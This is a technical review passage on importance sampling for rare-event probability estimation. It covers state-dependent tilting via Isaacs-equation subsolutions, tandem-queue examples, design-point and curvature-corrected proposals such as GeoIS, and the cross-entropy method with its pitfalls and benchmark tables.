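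For thresholds of 5 and −5, an equal mixture of normals with means 5 and −5 needs about 570 draws for a 10% relative error, the same as the one-sided problem. For thresholds of 5 and −6, taking only 1% of the draws from a normal with mean −6 reduces the relative variance from 10²³ to 5.7, so about 570 draws are again enough. Covering a second failure region therefore requires few extra draws once its position is known.

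Sadowsky and Bucklew had already explored such combinations in 1990. Glasserman and Wang fixed each of their own counterexamples with an estimator that gives explicit weight to the less probable paths. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, responded to the counterexamples by proving that certain mixtures of tilted distributions are asymptotically optimal for a broad class of problems.

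A mixture requires a list of dominating points that covers the entire failure region. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Uniformly Recurrent Markov Chains*, object that there is no general recipe for dividing a failure region into suitable parts. Some regions have no finite list. If failure means landing outside a circle around the origin, every point on the circle is equally probable, and no finite number of straight lines touching the circle can cover everything outside it. Lines slightly closer to the origin would cover it, but sampling would be somewhat less efficient. When the failure region is unknown, people have to search for the dominating points or learn them from samples.

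### Changing the tilt during a run

A mixture fixes its tilt before the run begins. Dupuis and Wang compare this to open-loop control, in which a controller follows a preset plan regardless of what happens. They propose the equivalent of feedback control, in which the simulation sets the tilt for each step based on the current state. If a run in the two-sided problem drifts downwards by chance, the proposal switches from an upward tilt to a downward one. They prove that such schemes can reach the best possible exponential rate for sums over a broad class of Markov chains, which are processes whose next step depends only on the current state.

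To find the right rule, they treat the design of the proposal as a game between the designer and an imaginary opponent. Let s be the sum so far divided by k, and t the fraction of the k steps already taken. The designer chooses the tilt θ to keep the second moment small, and the opponent chooses v, the average size of the next steps, to make it large. Each step adds a penalty of J(v) + θv − ψ(θ), where J(v) measures how improbable an average of v is and θv − ψ(θ) is minus the log weight per step. A path whose penalties sum to kC contributes about e^(−kC) to the second moment, so the opponent looks for the path to failure with the smallest total penalty, and the designer tries to make that smallest total as large as possible.

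Let W(s, t) be the value of the game from state s at time t. As k grows, it satisfies the Isaacs equation, the standard equation for games of this type:

∂W/∂t + max over θ, min over v, of [v ∂W/∂s + J(v) + θv − ψ(θ)] = 0

with W = 0 for failures at the end of the run. Solving it can be difficult, and the resulting tilts can be complicated. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, show that a solution is unnecessary. It is enough to find a subsolution, a smooth function W together with a tilt θ(s, t) such that, for every v,

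∂W/∂t + v ∂W/∂s + J(v) + θv − ψ(θ) ≥ 0

and W(s, 1) ≤ 0 for every failure s.

The first two terms are the rate at which W changes along the opponent's path, and the others are the penalty the opponent incurs. Adding up the inequality along the path shows that the total penalty is at least W(0, 0) minus the final value of W. At a failure the final value is at most 0, so the total penalty on every path to failure is at least W(0, 0). The second moment therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kW(0,0)), on the exponential scale. No unbiased estimator's second moment can shrink at more than twice the exponential rate of p, so a subsolution's proposal is efficient if W(0, 0) equals twice that rate.

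The ordinary tilt towards a corresponds to the function

W(s, t) = 2θ(a − s) − 2(1 − t)ψ(θ)

which satisfies the inequality for every v and starts at 2J(a), the best possible value. In the one-sided problem it is also at most 0 for every failure, so the proof is complete. In the two-sided problem it is positive for failures in the lower region, and the proof breaks down there. The remedy is to write down one such function for each region and take the smaller of the two. This has a kink where they cross, so Dupuis and Wang smooth it. At each step the simulation picks tilt i with probability proportional to exp(−Wᵢ/δ), where a small δ makes the switch between tilts sharper. Smoothing lowers the guaranteed rate by at most δ times the logarithm of the number of tilts.

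They tested this on the average of k standard normal variables, with failure below −0.25 or above 0.2. With δ = 0.02, the simulation chooses the upward tilt for the first step about three times in four, then adjusts the tilt as the run proceeds. For k = 500, 20,000 runs gave an estimate of 3.92 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 0.08 × 10⁻⁶. The true value is 3.88 × 10⁻⁶. A simple mixture would also do well on this problem. State-dependent tilts are more useful when the rules of the system change during a run.

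### Two queues in a row

Dupuis, Sezer and Wang (2007), in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Queueing Networks*, apply the method to a long-standing benchmark system. Jobs arrive at random at rate λ and queue for service at station 1, then at station 2. The service rates are μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₂ ≤ μ₁. The system starts empty and fails if the number of jobs in it reaches N before it empties again. The three rates are scaled to sum to one, so they give the probabilities that each step is an arrival, a service at station 1 or a service at station 2. A service drawn at an empty station has no effect.

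Parekh and Walrand had used a large deviations argument to propose swapping the arrival rate with the slower service rate. Arrivals then outpace departures and the system fills up. Each arrival multiplies the weight by λ/μ₂, and each service at station 2 multiplies it by μ₂/λ. A run that fails has N more arrivals than departures, so its weight is

w = (λ/μ₂)^N × (μ₂/λ)^(number of idle services at station 2)

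The first factor is the same for all failures. The second comes from services drawn while station 2 is empty, which remove no job but still change the weight. With λ = 0.1 and both service rates at 0.45, each such service multiplies the weight by 4.5. A run that spends a long time with station 2 empty can build up a very large weight, and for these rates the variance is infinite.

Checking the subsolution conditions exposes the fault before any simulation. For this system, W is a function of the two queue lengths and must satisfy an extra condition for each station when that station is empty. When station 2 is empty, W must not decrease as the queue there lengthens. The function corresponding to the swapped rates does decrease in that direction, so it is not a subsolution.

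Dupuis and colleagues repair it with three functions. Away from the boundary, their proposal uses the swapped rates. Near the boundary where station 2 is empty, it swaps the arrival rate with station 1's service rate and leaves station 2's at 0.45, for the rates above, so idle services at station 2 no longer change the weight. Near the empty state, it uses the nominal rates. Smoothing blends the three functions, and they prove that the scheme is logarithmically efficient if the smoothing shrinks at a suitable pace as N grows.

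For N = 20, the true probability is 6.0 × 10⁻¹². Six estimates from 20,000 runs each, with three levels of smoothing, were between 5.5 × 10⁻¹² and 6.3 × 10⁻¹², with standard errors between 3% and 8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 × 10¹³ runs for a relative error of 10%. For N = 50, 20,000 runs gave an estimate of 3.75 × 10⁻³¹, against a true value of 3.80 × 10⁻³¹. The paper extends the construction to any number of stations in a row and to a two-station network with feedback.

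Choi and Glynn describe state-dependent schemes as hard to implement, whereas Dupuis and colleagues report that theirs runs practically as fast as a fixed tilt. Both can be right, because the difficulty is mainly in deriving the scheme. The analyst needs a state that summarises the run so far, the probabilities of every possible step from that state, and a function that satisfies the inequalities everywhere, including at each boundary where the rules change. A model of two queues has two such boundaries. In a model written as a program, any branch that changes how the run can continue may add another.

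## Sampling around the most probable failure point

Structural engineers arrived at nearly the same proposal through geometry. Their models can be slow to run, so they began with formulas that estimate a failure probability from a single point, the most probable failure point. Later they centred a proposal on that point. Two papers from 2026 improve on this by fitting the proposal to how failures spread around the point.

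### The limit state and the design point

A limit-state function g measures a system's margin against failure. It is positive while the system works and zero or negative when it fails. For a beam, g could be its strength minus the load on it.

The next step is to express every input in terms of independent standard normal variables. An input x with cumulative distribution function H becomes

u = Φ⁻¹(H(x))

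where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A repair that takes three hours when the mean is one hour becomes u = 1.65, for example. If the inputs depend on one another, the Rosenblatt transformation converts them one at a time, using the distribution of each input given the earlier ones.

In these coordinates the density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the most probable failure point is the failure point closest to the origin. Engineers call it the design point, u\*, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) credits this definition to Hasofer and Lind in 1974. Unlike Cornell's 1969 index, which is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, β stays the same when an engineer rewrites the same failure condition, for example as the logarithm of strength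 over load.

Suppose the beam's strength is normal with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and the load is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Then g = 100 + 20u₁ − 15u₂, and the closest point to the origin with g = 0 is (−3.2, 2.4), at distance β = 4. At this point the strength and the load are both 136. The squared components of the direction to it show how much each input matters to the failure, 64% for strength and 36% for load. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) calls them importance factors.

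The design point minimises |u|² subject to g(u) ≤ 0. A common way to find it is to replace g by its linear approximation at the current guess, move to the point closest to the origin where that approximation is zero, and repeat. This requires the gradient of g. For a model that solves a differential equation, one extra solve of the adjoint equation gives the derivatives with respect to all inputs, so the search can remain practical with thousands of inputs.

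### Estimating the probability without sampling

The first-order reliability method replaces the failure boundary by a flat surface through the design point:

p ≈ Φ(−β)

For the beam this gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is exact because g is linear. The second-order method replaces the boundary by a parabola with the same curvature. Breitung's formula of 1984 is

p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

where the κᵢ are the principal curvatures of the boundary at the design point, positive where it bends away from the origin. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) warns that the formula is less accurate when β is small or moderate.

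As an example of both methods, suppose failure occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 5 + ¼(x₁² + … + x_d²), where the xᵢ are also standard normal. The design point is at distance 5 from the origin, and every curvature at that point is ½, so each curved direction multiplies the first-order estimate by 3.5^(−1/2) ≈ 0.53.

| | One curved direction | Ten curved directions |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
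| First-order estimate | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Second-order estimate | 1.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With ten curved directions, the first-order estimate is 770 times too high and the second-order estimate is 47% too high. *Asymptotic analysis of rare events in high dimensions* (2025) relates the second-order error to the dimension. One of the ratios that control this error is d²/β², which here is 0.04 with one curved direction and 4 with ten. More computing time does not make either formula more accurate, so engineers add sampling.

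### Moving the proposal to the design point

Eshra, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2024), in *A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification*, describe proposals centred on design points as an early approach to the problem. The simplest version draws from a normal distribution with mean u\* and the original variances. Its weight is

w(u) = exp(−u\*·u + β²/2)

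Moving the mean to u\* is the exponential tilt with θ = u\*. In standard Gaussian space the rate function is |u|²/2, so the failure point with the smallest rate is the one closest to the origin. Large deviations theory and structural reliability therefore use the same point. The earlier normal example, with its mean moved to 5, is the one-dimensional case.

The match holds only in Gaussian space, and the choice of coordinates can determine whether a tilt works. When failure means that ten repairs together last at least 30 hours, tilting the exponential distributions needed about 790 draws for a relative error of 10%. In Gaussian coordinates, the design point has every repair lasting three hours, and β = 5.21. The first-order estimate is 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 75 times too low, and the second-order estimate is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 2.5 times too high. The boundary curves towards the origin in these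 coordinates, with βκ = −0.69 in each of nine directions. This curvature puts failures inside the ball that Dieker and Mandjes require to contain none, so the Gaussian shift is not even logarithmically efficient.

### Failures lie in a thin layer

Shifting the proposal to the most probable failure point wastes draws even when it is logarithmically efficient. In the normal example, failures lie on average only 0.19 above the threshold of 5, while the proposal spreads its draws over a distance of about 1. Half of the draws fall below the threshold, and many of the rest land so far above it that they carry little weight. At a threshold of 50, failures would lie about ten times closer to the threshold on average, but the proposal would be just as wide.

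*Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) derives how many draws are needed when sampling around the most probable failure point. The paper fixes the failure region and gives every input variance ε, so failure becomes rarer as ε shrinks. In standard units, β then grows as ε^(−1/2), while each product βκᵢ stays the same. The paper proves that the coefficient of variation of a single draw grows as ε^(−1/4). The number of draws needed for a fixed relative error therefore grows as ε^(−1/2), in proportion to β.

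For a flat boundary, their formula gives a relative second moment of M ≈ 1.25β. A curved direction with b = βκ multiplies this by

(1 + b)/√(1 + 2b)

This factor is finite only if b is above −1/2, and the ten repairs violate that condition. In the worked case b = 2.5, so in the limit each direction multiplies M by 1.43, and ten directions by about 35. At β = 5 the increase is larger. The shifted proposal needs about 570 draws for a flat boundary, 890 with one curved direction and 44,000 with ten.

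The number of draws needed grows slowly by comparison as failure becomes rarer. Reducing ε a hundredfold multiplies it by ten, and in one of the tests by Li and colleagues the same reduction lowers the probability from 1.2 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. In most practical cases, curvature in many directions is a bigger problem than the ε^(−1/4) rate.

### Fitting the shape in a few directions

One remedy is to learn a better Gaussian from samples, but estimating a full covariance matrix takes far more samples than there are inputs. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) therefore fits the Gaussian only in a small subspace, which contains the direction to the design point and the directions in which the boundary curves most strongly. All other directions keep their nominal distribution. The algorithm starts from the shifted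 Gaussian, then alternates between sampling and refitting the mean and covariance, reusing all earlier samples.

Tong and Stadler tested their method on a boundary that curves in only one direction, with 2, 334 and 1,000 inputs and a failure probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. The results hardly changed with the number of inputs. The plain shift had about four times the coefficient of variation, so it would need about 16 times as many draws for the same accuracy. The test suits the method, because two directions describe the failure completely. Tong and Stadler say they have no guarantee for the choice of subspace, but a poor choice makes the proposal less efficient, not the answer wrong. The version that performed best weights each sample by the mixture of all proposals used so far. They saw no sign of bias in this version but cannot prove it is unbiased.

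### Cancelling the error with a control variate

Li and colleagues first keep the shifted proposal and correct its estimate with a control variate, a second quantity computed from the same draws whose exact mean is known. Their control variate is nearly the same estimator, applied to the parabola instead of the true failure region, and the second-order formula gives its mean. If the draws overestimate the parabola's probability, they probably overestimate the true failure probability too, so the method subtracts the excess.

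The two estimators differ mainly on draws that land between the true boundary and the parabola. The thickness of this strip relative to the layer of important failures shrinks in proportion to √ε. The remaining variance is therefore smaller than the original variance by a factor of √ε, which cancels the original's growth and keeps the coefficient of variation bounded.

The adjustment that gives the control variate an exact mean also gives it infinite variance, because of extremely distant draws. Li and colleagues therefore prove the result for a version that discards those draws, and show that, as the noise shrinks, the two versions almost always agree in a finite run.

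### A proposal shaped like the failures

Their other remedy changes the proposal itself. Let x be the coordinates along the boundary at the design point, and let the parabola have height q(x) = ½Σκᵢxᵢ² above the flat surface through that point. A point at height v = q(x) + y has a nominal density proportional to

exp(−½Σ(1 + βκᵢ)xᵢ²) · exp(−βy) · exp(−v²/2)

The first factor describes independent normal variables with variances 1/(1 + βκᵢ). For y above zero, the second describes an exponential variable with mean 1/β, which matches the thin layer. The third is close to one for typical failures when β is large. So the proposal can use the normal distributions for x and the exponential distribution for y, with the third factor included in the weight.

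Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) independently developed essentially the same proposal, which they call GeoIS, in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*. Both groups add a component below the parabola because the true boundary may dip below it in places. Without this component, the proposal would miss the failures there and the estimate would be biased.

GeoIS adds y with probability s and subtracts it with probability 1 − s. Its estimate is

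p̂ = p₂ × (1/n) Σ Wᵢ, with p₂ = [φ(β)/β] ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2)

where φ is the standard normal density. A failure above the parabola has W = exp(−v²/2)/s, a failure below it has W = exp(−v²/2 + 2βy)/(1 − s), and all other draws have W = 0. Since p₂ is a close variant of the second-order estimate, the simulation only has to estimate how far the formula is off.

For a 10% relative error in the worked case, GeoIS with s = ½ needs about 100 draws with one curved direction and about 120 with ten. The shifted Gaussian needed 890 and 44,000, respectively. The lower component is unnecessary here because the boundary is exactly a parabola. Without it, about nine draws are enough for the case with ten curved directions.

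Li and colleagues instead shrink the share of draws below the parabola in proportion to √ε. The estimator's coefficient of variation then falls as ε^(1/4), so it becomes more accurate as the event becomes rarer. They prove this only for draws within a fixed distance of the design point along the boundary. Their analysis of the Kullback-Leibler divergence agrees with this result and does not need the restriction. The critical number of draws, exp(D), grows in proportion to β for the shifted Gaussian and tends to one for the new proposal.

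### Tests with thousands of inputs

Li and colleagues compared six samplers on a two-dimensional random process simulated in 2,000 time steps, so each run has 4,000 Gaussian inputs. A run fails when a combination of its two final values reaches 3. They tested 16 noise levels, with failure probabilities from 0.19 down to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, and used 100,000 runs per estimate.

Plain Monte Carlo became unusable as the noise fell, and the shifted Gaussian's error grew at the predicted rate. Adding a control variate to the shifted Gaussian reduced its error greatly. A Gaussian fitted by the cross-entropy method in an eight-dimensional subspace had a roughly constant error, but the error was much larger in some repetitions because the Gaussian's tail is thinner than the exponential tail of the failures. The curvature-corrected proposal's error shrank with the noise, and adding a control variate to this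 proposal gave the smallest error.

Their harder test uses the Korteweg-de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, with random forcing and 2,000 inputs. Failure means the wave reaches a height of about 8.4 at one location at the final time. They computed the 100 strongest curvature directions once and used them at every noise level. The table gives the median relative error with 10,000 draws.

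| Failure probability | Shifted Gaussian | Shifted, with control variate | Curvature-corrected | Curvature-corrected, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8.3% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ | 14.1% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

At the smallest probability, the curvature-corrected proposal needs about 300 times fewer draws than the shifted Gaussian. At 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is closer to what engineers need, it needs three times fewer, or nearly six times fewer with damping, which weakens the curvature correction as the noise grows. At 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, the undamped version does worse than the plain shift. The boundary curves so strongly in one direction (βκ ≈ 57) that the proposal is only about an eighth as wide as the nominal distribution in that direction. When the noise is large, failures extend beyond the region where the parabola is accurate.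 The narrow proposal seldom reaches them, and the few draws that do carry very large weights. The errors changed little between 1,000 and 4,000 inputs, because a finer time grid adds inputs but hardly any new curvature.

### How the GeoIS error depends on dimension

Li and colleagues keep the number of inputs fixed while the noise goes to zero. Wang and colleagues wanted a bound for a given dimension and a given rarity, including cases where the second-order formula is still inaccurate. For n draws and d directions along the boundary, they show that the relative mean squared error is

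(1/n) [(1 + A)/s − 1 + B/(1 − s)]

plus an exponentially small term. A measures how far the failures above the parabola depart from the proposal's shape, and B is the cost of covering those below it. Both have explicit bounds, up to absolute constants. The main term is usually d/β times a measure of the boundary's third derivatives, and other terms grow as d²/β². The result applies to runs in which no draw from the lower component lands far from the design point, which is true of nearly all runs unless n is exponentially large.

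For an exact parabola, B is zero, the restriction disappears and the bound has no unknown constants:

A ≤ exp(3τ²d²/(4β²) + 2/β²) − 1

where τ is the largest value of |βκᵢ|/(1 + βκᵢ). With ten curved directions in the worked case, this gives A ≤ 4.0, while the true value is 0.09. The bound therefore guarantees 10% accuracy with s = ½ after about 900 draws, when 120 are enough.

The guaranteed number of draws stays bounded as failure becomes rarer, provided d does not grow too quickly. If failure becomes rarer because the failure region is scaled up, d can grow as fast as β. If a region of fixed size with a strongly convex boundary moves away from the origin instead, d can grow only as fast as √β. Beyond these limits, the guarantee allows the number of draws to increase exponentially. The general result also assumes β² ≥ 2(d + 1), so at β = 5, where the first-order failure probability is about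 3 × 10⁻⁷, d can be at most 11.

The method works well outside this range when only a few directions matter. Wang and colleagues tested it on a diffusion problem with d = 149 and β ≈ 3.5, far outside the assumption. With s = 0.9, GeoIS had about a tenth of the squared error of Tong and Stadler's adaptive method, while a Gaussian with a full fitted covariance failed. With s = ½, GeoIS only matched the adaptive method. The comparison excludes the work of computing the curvature, which for GeoIS takes one forward and one adjoint solve per direction. On a portfolio-loss problem without such low-dimensional structure, GeoIS needed about a tenth as many draws as the shifted Gaussian with s = ½, and a fortieth as many with s = 0.9.

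Wang and colleagues also argue against the competing proof that the neighbourhood Li and colleagues fix has to widen as the number of draws increases. The constant in the error depends on the neighbourhood's size, but Li and colleagues do not quantify how, so the true error might fall more slowly than the usual rate.

### What these methods assume

All of these samplers require a smooth boundary near the design point, and finding that point usually requires gradients. Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-free importance sampling scheme for efficient reliability estimation*, note that analytical gradients are sometimes infeasible and that numerical ones take too much computation in high dimension, so they use a Markov chain method that needs only values of g. When a program makes discrete choices, such as whether a power line fails, its output in Gaussian coordinates jumps as an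 input crosses a cut-off. The output is flat on either side, so the gradient gives no direction towards failure.

The theory also assumes that one design point dominates, which Li and colleagues say is hard to verify in high dimensions. In their wave problem, they searched from different starting points and found other local minima. All were less probable than the design point, so they do not matter in the small-noise limit, but they contribute when the noise is large.

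*FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) gives a two-input example in which a parabola-shaped boundary has design points at distances 2.91 and 3.09 on opposite sides of the origin. The first-order estimate from both points is 2.82 × 10⁻³, and the farther point contributes about 35% of it. A search that stops at the closest point would miss that share. According to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023), the search may not find the closest point either, because it relies on g falling steadily on the way there.

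## Learning the proposal from samples: the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns the proposal from samples over several rounds. The analyst only has to run the simulator under altered probabilities and score how close each run came to failing. The method doesn't need gradients or a smooth failure boundary. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) describes its version as automatic and requiring no domain knowledge, even for simulators whose output is random when the inputs are fixed.

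In *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (2005), de Boer, Kroese and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network of five links. The link lengths are exponentially distributed with means between 0.1 and 0.4, and failure means that the shortest path across the network is at least 2. Five rounds of 1,000 runs fitted new means, and 100,000 further runs gave an estimated failure probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo took 100 million runs and about 2,000 times as much computing time for the same accuracy. The fit raised the mean of one link from 0.25 to 1.69 and of another from 0.40 to 1.90, but raised a third only from 0.10 to 0.13. The method learned which links to lengthen from the samples alone, whereas Owen had to work out from the project plan which tasks to lengthen.

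### Why minimise divergence instead of variance

In 1997 Rubinstein searched a family of proposals for the member whose estimator has the smallest variance. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein (2002), in *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities Using Cross-Entropy*, explain that the variance is generally not a convex function of the parameters, so the search can stop at a local minimum, and that even simple families have no formula for the best parameters. In 1999 Rubinstein instead minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the zero-variance distribution q⋆.

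Let q_v be the member of the family with parameters v. Its divergence from q⋆ is

D(q⋆‖q_v) = ∫ q⋆(x) ln q⋆(x) dx − ∫ q⋆(x) ln q_v(x) dx

Only the second integral depends on v. Since q⋆(x) = I(x) f(x)/p, minimising D means maximising

E_f[I(X) ln q_v(X)]

The unknown p only scales this expression, so it drops out. Failures are rare under f, so the method draws x₁, …, xₙ from some other proposal q_u, with weights w(x) = f(x)/q_u(x), and maximises

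Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) ln q_v(xᵢ)

This is ordinary maximum likelihood with weights: it fits q_v to the failures as if each had occurred w(xᵢ) times. For the normal, exponential, Poisson and other exponential families, with the mean as the parameter, the solution is a weighted average:

v̂ = Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

So the cross-entropy method also produces an exponential tilt, but it moves the mean to the average failure, whereas large deviations theory moves it to the most probable one. For a standard normal above 5, the new mean is 5.19 instead of 5. For ten repairs lasting at least 30 hours in total, it is 3.14 hours per repair instead of 3.

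Heavy-tailed variables cannot be exponentially tilted towards large values, but a change of variables can avoid this problem. For example, Kroese and colleagues write a Weibull variable as a power of an exponential variable and fit the exponential variable's mean. In a test with ten dependent heavy-tailed inputs, they adapted only the scale of a shared random factor. After three rounds of 1,000 runs, a final million runs gave an estimated probability of 3.91 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 1.2%.

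The closed-form cross-entropy update can give a worse proposal than minimising variance numerically. Badowski (2019), in *Adaptive importance sampling via minimization of estimators of cross-entropy*, proves that when the family contains a zero-variance proposal, and under suitable conditions, parameters fitted by minimising cross-entropy scatter about twice as widely as those fitted by minimising variance. Badowski also shows that the estimated variance is convex for exponential tilting, so a numerical search cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum. In experiments on a particle moving randomly in a potential, minimising variance gave better proposals than minimising cross-entropy. If each run of the simulator takes minutes, a better proposal may well justify the extra numerical work.

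### The multilevel algorithm

The weighted average is useless if the sample contains no failures, so the algorithm starts with an easier event and makes it harder in stages. Let S(x) be the score of a run and γ the score at which it counts as a failure.

1. Take the nominal distribution as the first proposal. Choose a sample size N and an elite fraction ρ, usually between 1% and 10%.
2. Draw N runs from the current proposal and sort them by score. The new level is the score that the best fraction ρ of the runs reach. If it is above γ, use γ.
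3. Keep the runs at or above the level, called the elite samples. Weight each by its nominal density over its density under the current proposal, and refit the parameters with the formula above.
4. If the level is still below γ, return to step 2 with the new proposal.
5. Otherwise fix the proposal, draw a fresh and usually larger sample from it, and estimate p.

For a standard normal above 5, with ρ = 10% and only the mean adapted, four rounds are enough. These are the values for very large samples:

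| Round | Mean of the proposal | Level | Fitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 | 5.19 |

In the fourth round, 42% of the draws exceed 5, so the algorithm sets the level to 5 and stops after the refit. The final proposal is about as efficient as the one with mean 5. With 1,000 draws per round, the whole calculation therefore takes under 5,000 draws to reach a relative error of 10%.

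The weights in step 3 are always relative to the nominal distribution. Without them, each refit would move the mean further beyond 5. That movement is useful when searching for a maximum, so de Boer and colleagues drop the weights when they use the method for optimisation, for example to split a network into two parts.

Step 5 draws a fresh sample because refitting adapts the new proposal to chance features of the old sample, so reusing the old sample as if it came from the new proposal would bias the estimate. With a fresh sample the estimate is unbiased even if the fit is poor, provided the proposal can produce every failure. Kroese and colleagues suggest 1,000 runs per round for fitting and 100,000 for the estimate. Discarding the training runs is wasteful when runs are slow. Some adaptive methods keep all past samples, which makes it harder to prove that the estimate is right.

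### How the samples can mislead the fit

The score must rise at comparable rates on the way to every kind of failure. Suppose that x and y are independent standard normal variables and that failure means either one exceeds 5. The score "the larger of x and y³/25" exceeds 5 on exactly these failures. In the first round, a sample is elite if x exceeds about 1.29 or y exceeds about 3.18, and fewer than one elite sample in a hundred qualifies because of y. The proposal therefore shifts toward large x, later rounds almost never produce a large y, and the final estimate is about half the true probability. The fresh sample does not reveal the error, because it comes from the same proposal. If a program reports only whether the run failed, there are no intermediate levels, and the first round is plain Monte Carlo.

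The method can miss a failure region even with a good score. In Owen's example with the larger of two normal variables, the score treated both variables alike, but the method still ended up on one side. The family of proposals can also be too simple. If failure means landing above 5 or below −5, the failures average to zero, so the best single mean is zero and the method stays near plain sampling, unless chance pushes it to one side. Brereton, Chan and Kroese (2011), in *Fitting mixture importance sampling distributions via improved cross-entropy*, address such cases by fitting a mixture of tilts adaptively. The usual fitting procedure is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning samples to components and refitting each component. It needs the number of components in advance, which Geyer, Papaioannou and Straub (2019), in *Cross entropy based importance sampling using Gaussian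 densities*, estimate by clustering the samples.

Fitting more parameters can also make the proposal too narrow. In the normal example, fitting the variance along with the mean shrinks the variance to 0.17 after the first round. The next level is only 2.28 instead of 3.04, and the algorithm takes seven rounds to reach 5. From the second round on, the weights in the refit have infinite variance because the proposal's tail is too thin. With many inputs and few elite samples, a fitted covariance matrix can have zero variance in some directions.

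The problem is worse for discrete choices, because a value that no elite sample took gets a fitted probability of zero and the proposal can never draw it again. De Boer and colleagues therefore move the parameters only part of the way to the new fit, usually between 40% and 90%. They recommend this mainly for optimisation, but in estimation it also prevents the proposal from giving failures zero probability. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, use a prior distribution to limit overfitting in networks with dependent components.

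Even when the method works, the quality of the proposal depends on the random samples used to fit it. Tuffin and Ridder estimated the probability that an exponential variable with mean 1 falls below 0.01. They repeated the procedure 100 times, and each fit used 1,000 runs, about ten of which were failures. The variance of the final estimator was more than eight times larger in the worst repetition than in the best.

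More parameters make this worse. Kroese and colleagues estimated the probability of at least 48 successes in 80 independent trials, each with a 10% chance of success. They adapted all 80 probabilities, using 50,000 runs over five rounds. A typical final estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, but the true value is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, more than five standard errors higher. When they instead fitted the probabilities to 10,000 draws that a Markov chain made directly from the failure region, the estimate was 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 1%. They note that larger samples in each round would also have helped, though this becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows.

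Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein's test on a production line supports the same conclusion. Ten jobs pass through five stations, giving 50 random service times, and failure means that the last job finishes after a deadline. For one deadline, their average estimate of the failure probability was 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, whereas plain Monte Carlo with the same computing time produced no failures. But that average comes from 100 repetitions, and its confidence interval implies a relative error of about 170% for a single repetition. They used only 2,000 runs in that case, which was enough to find the right order of magnitude but not to give a usable estimate.

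### Smoothed levels and flexible mixtures

With an elite fraction of 10%, each refit ignores 90% of the runs. In 2019 Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub published an improved cross-entropy method that uses all of them. They replace the indicator by a smooth function of the limit-state function g, which is zero or negative at failure:

h(x) = Φ(−g(x)/σ)

For the normal example, g(x) = 5 − x. With σ = 2, a draw at 1 counts as 0.02 of a failure, a draw at 3 as 0.16 and a draw at 5 as 0.5. As σ shrinks to zero, h becomes the true indicator. In each round the algorithm picks the next σ so that the weights vary by a set amount. This keeps successive targets close enough that the current sample can represent the next target. The algorithm stops when h is close enough to the indicator on the sampled runs.

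The method is usually combined with a mixture that describes the direction and the distance from the origin separately. A software page from a group at the Technical University of Munich, *Cross Entropy Method and Improved Cross Entropy Method*, recommends this mixture for up to moderately high dimensions and advises against the Gaussian families above 20 inputs.

The algorithm also avoids a separate final run by estimating p from the last round's draws. The proposal was fixed before those draws, but the stopping rule depends on them and is more likely to stop after a round with many failures. The estimate is therefore not exactly unbiased.

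*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, by Gao and Karniadakis, presents Safe-ICE, which makes two changes to this method. First, it begins with draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reach distant regions more often, and shifts to the usual light-tailed mixture as σ falls. Second, it starts with 20 components and adds a penalty to the fit that removes redundant ones. Gao and Karniadakis ran each method 50 times with 1,000 draws per round. For the rarest setting of each problem, the table gives the error of the average estimate, followed by the coefficient of variation of a single estimate.

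| Problem | Safe-ICE | Improved method, fewer components | Improved method, more components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 1.5%, 9% | 3.7%, 12% | 58%, 100% |
| Three failure regions | 8.4%, 15% | 24%, 7% | 31%, 32% |
| Two opposite regions | 0.01%, 6% | 23%, 32% | 24%, 33% |
| Oscillator, ten inputs | 0.01%, 16% | 2.8%, 18% | 9.9%, 40% |
| Heat flow, ten inputs | 0.6%, 4% | 1.3%, 4% | 9.2%, 30% |

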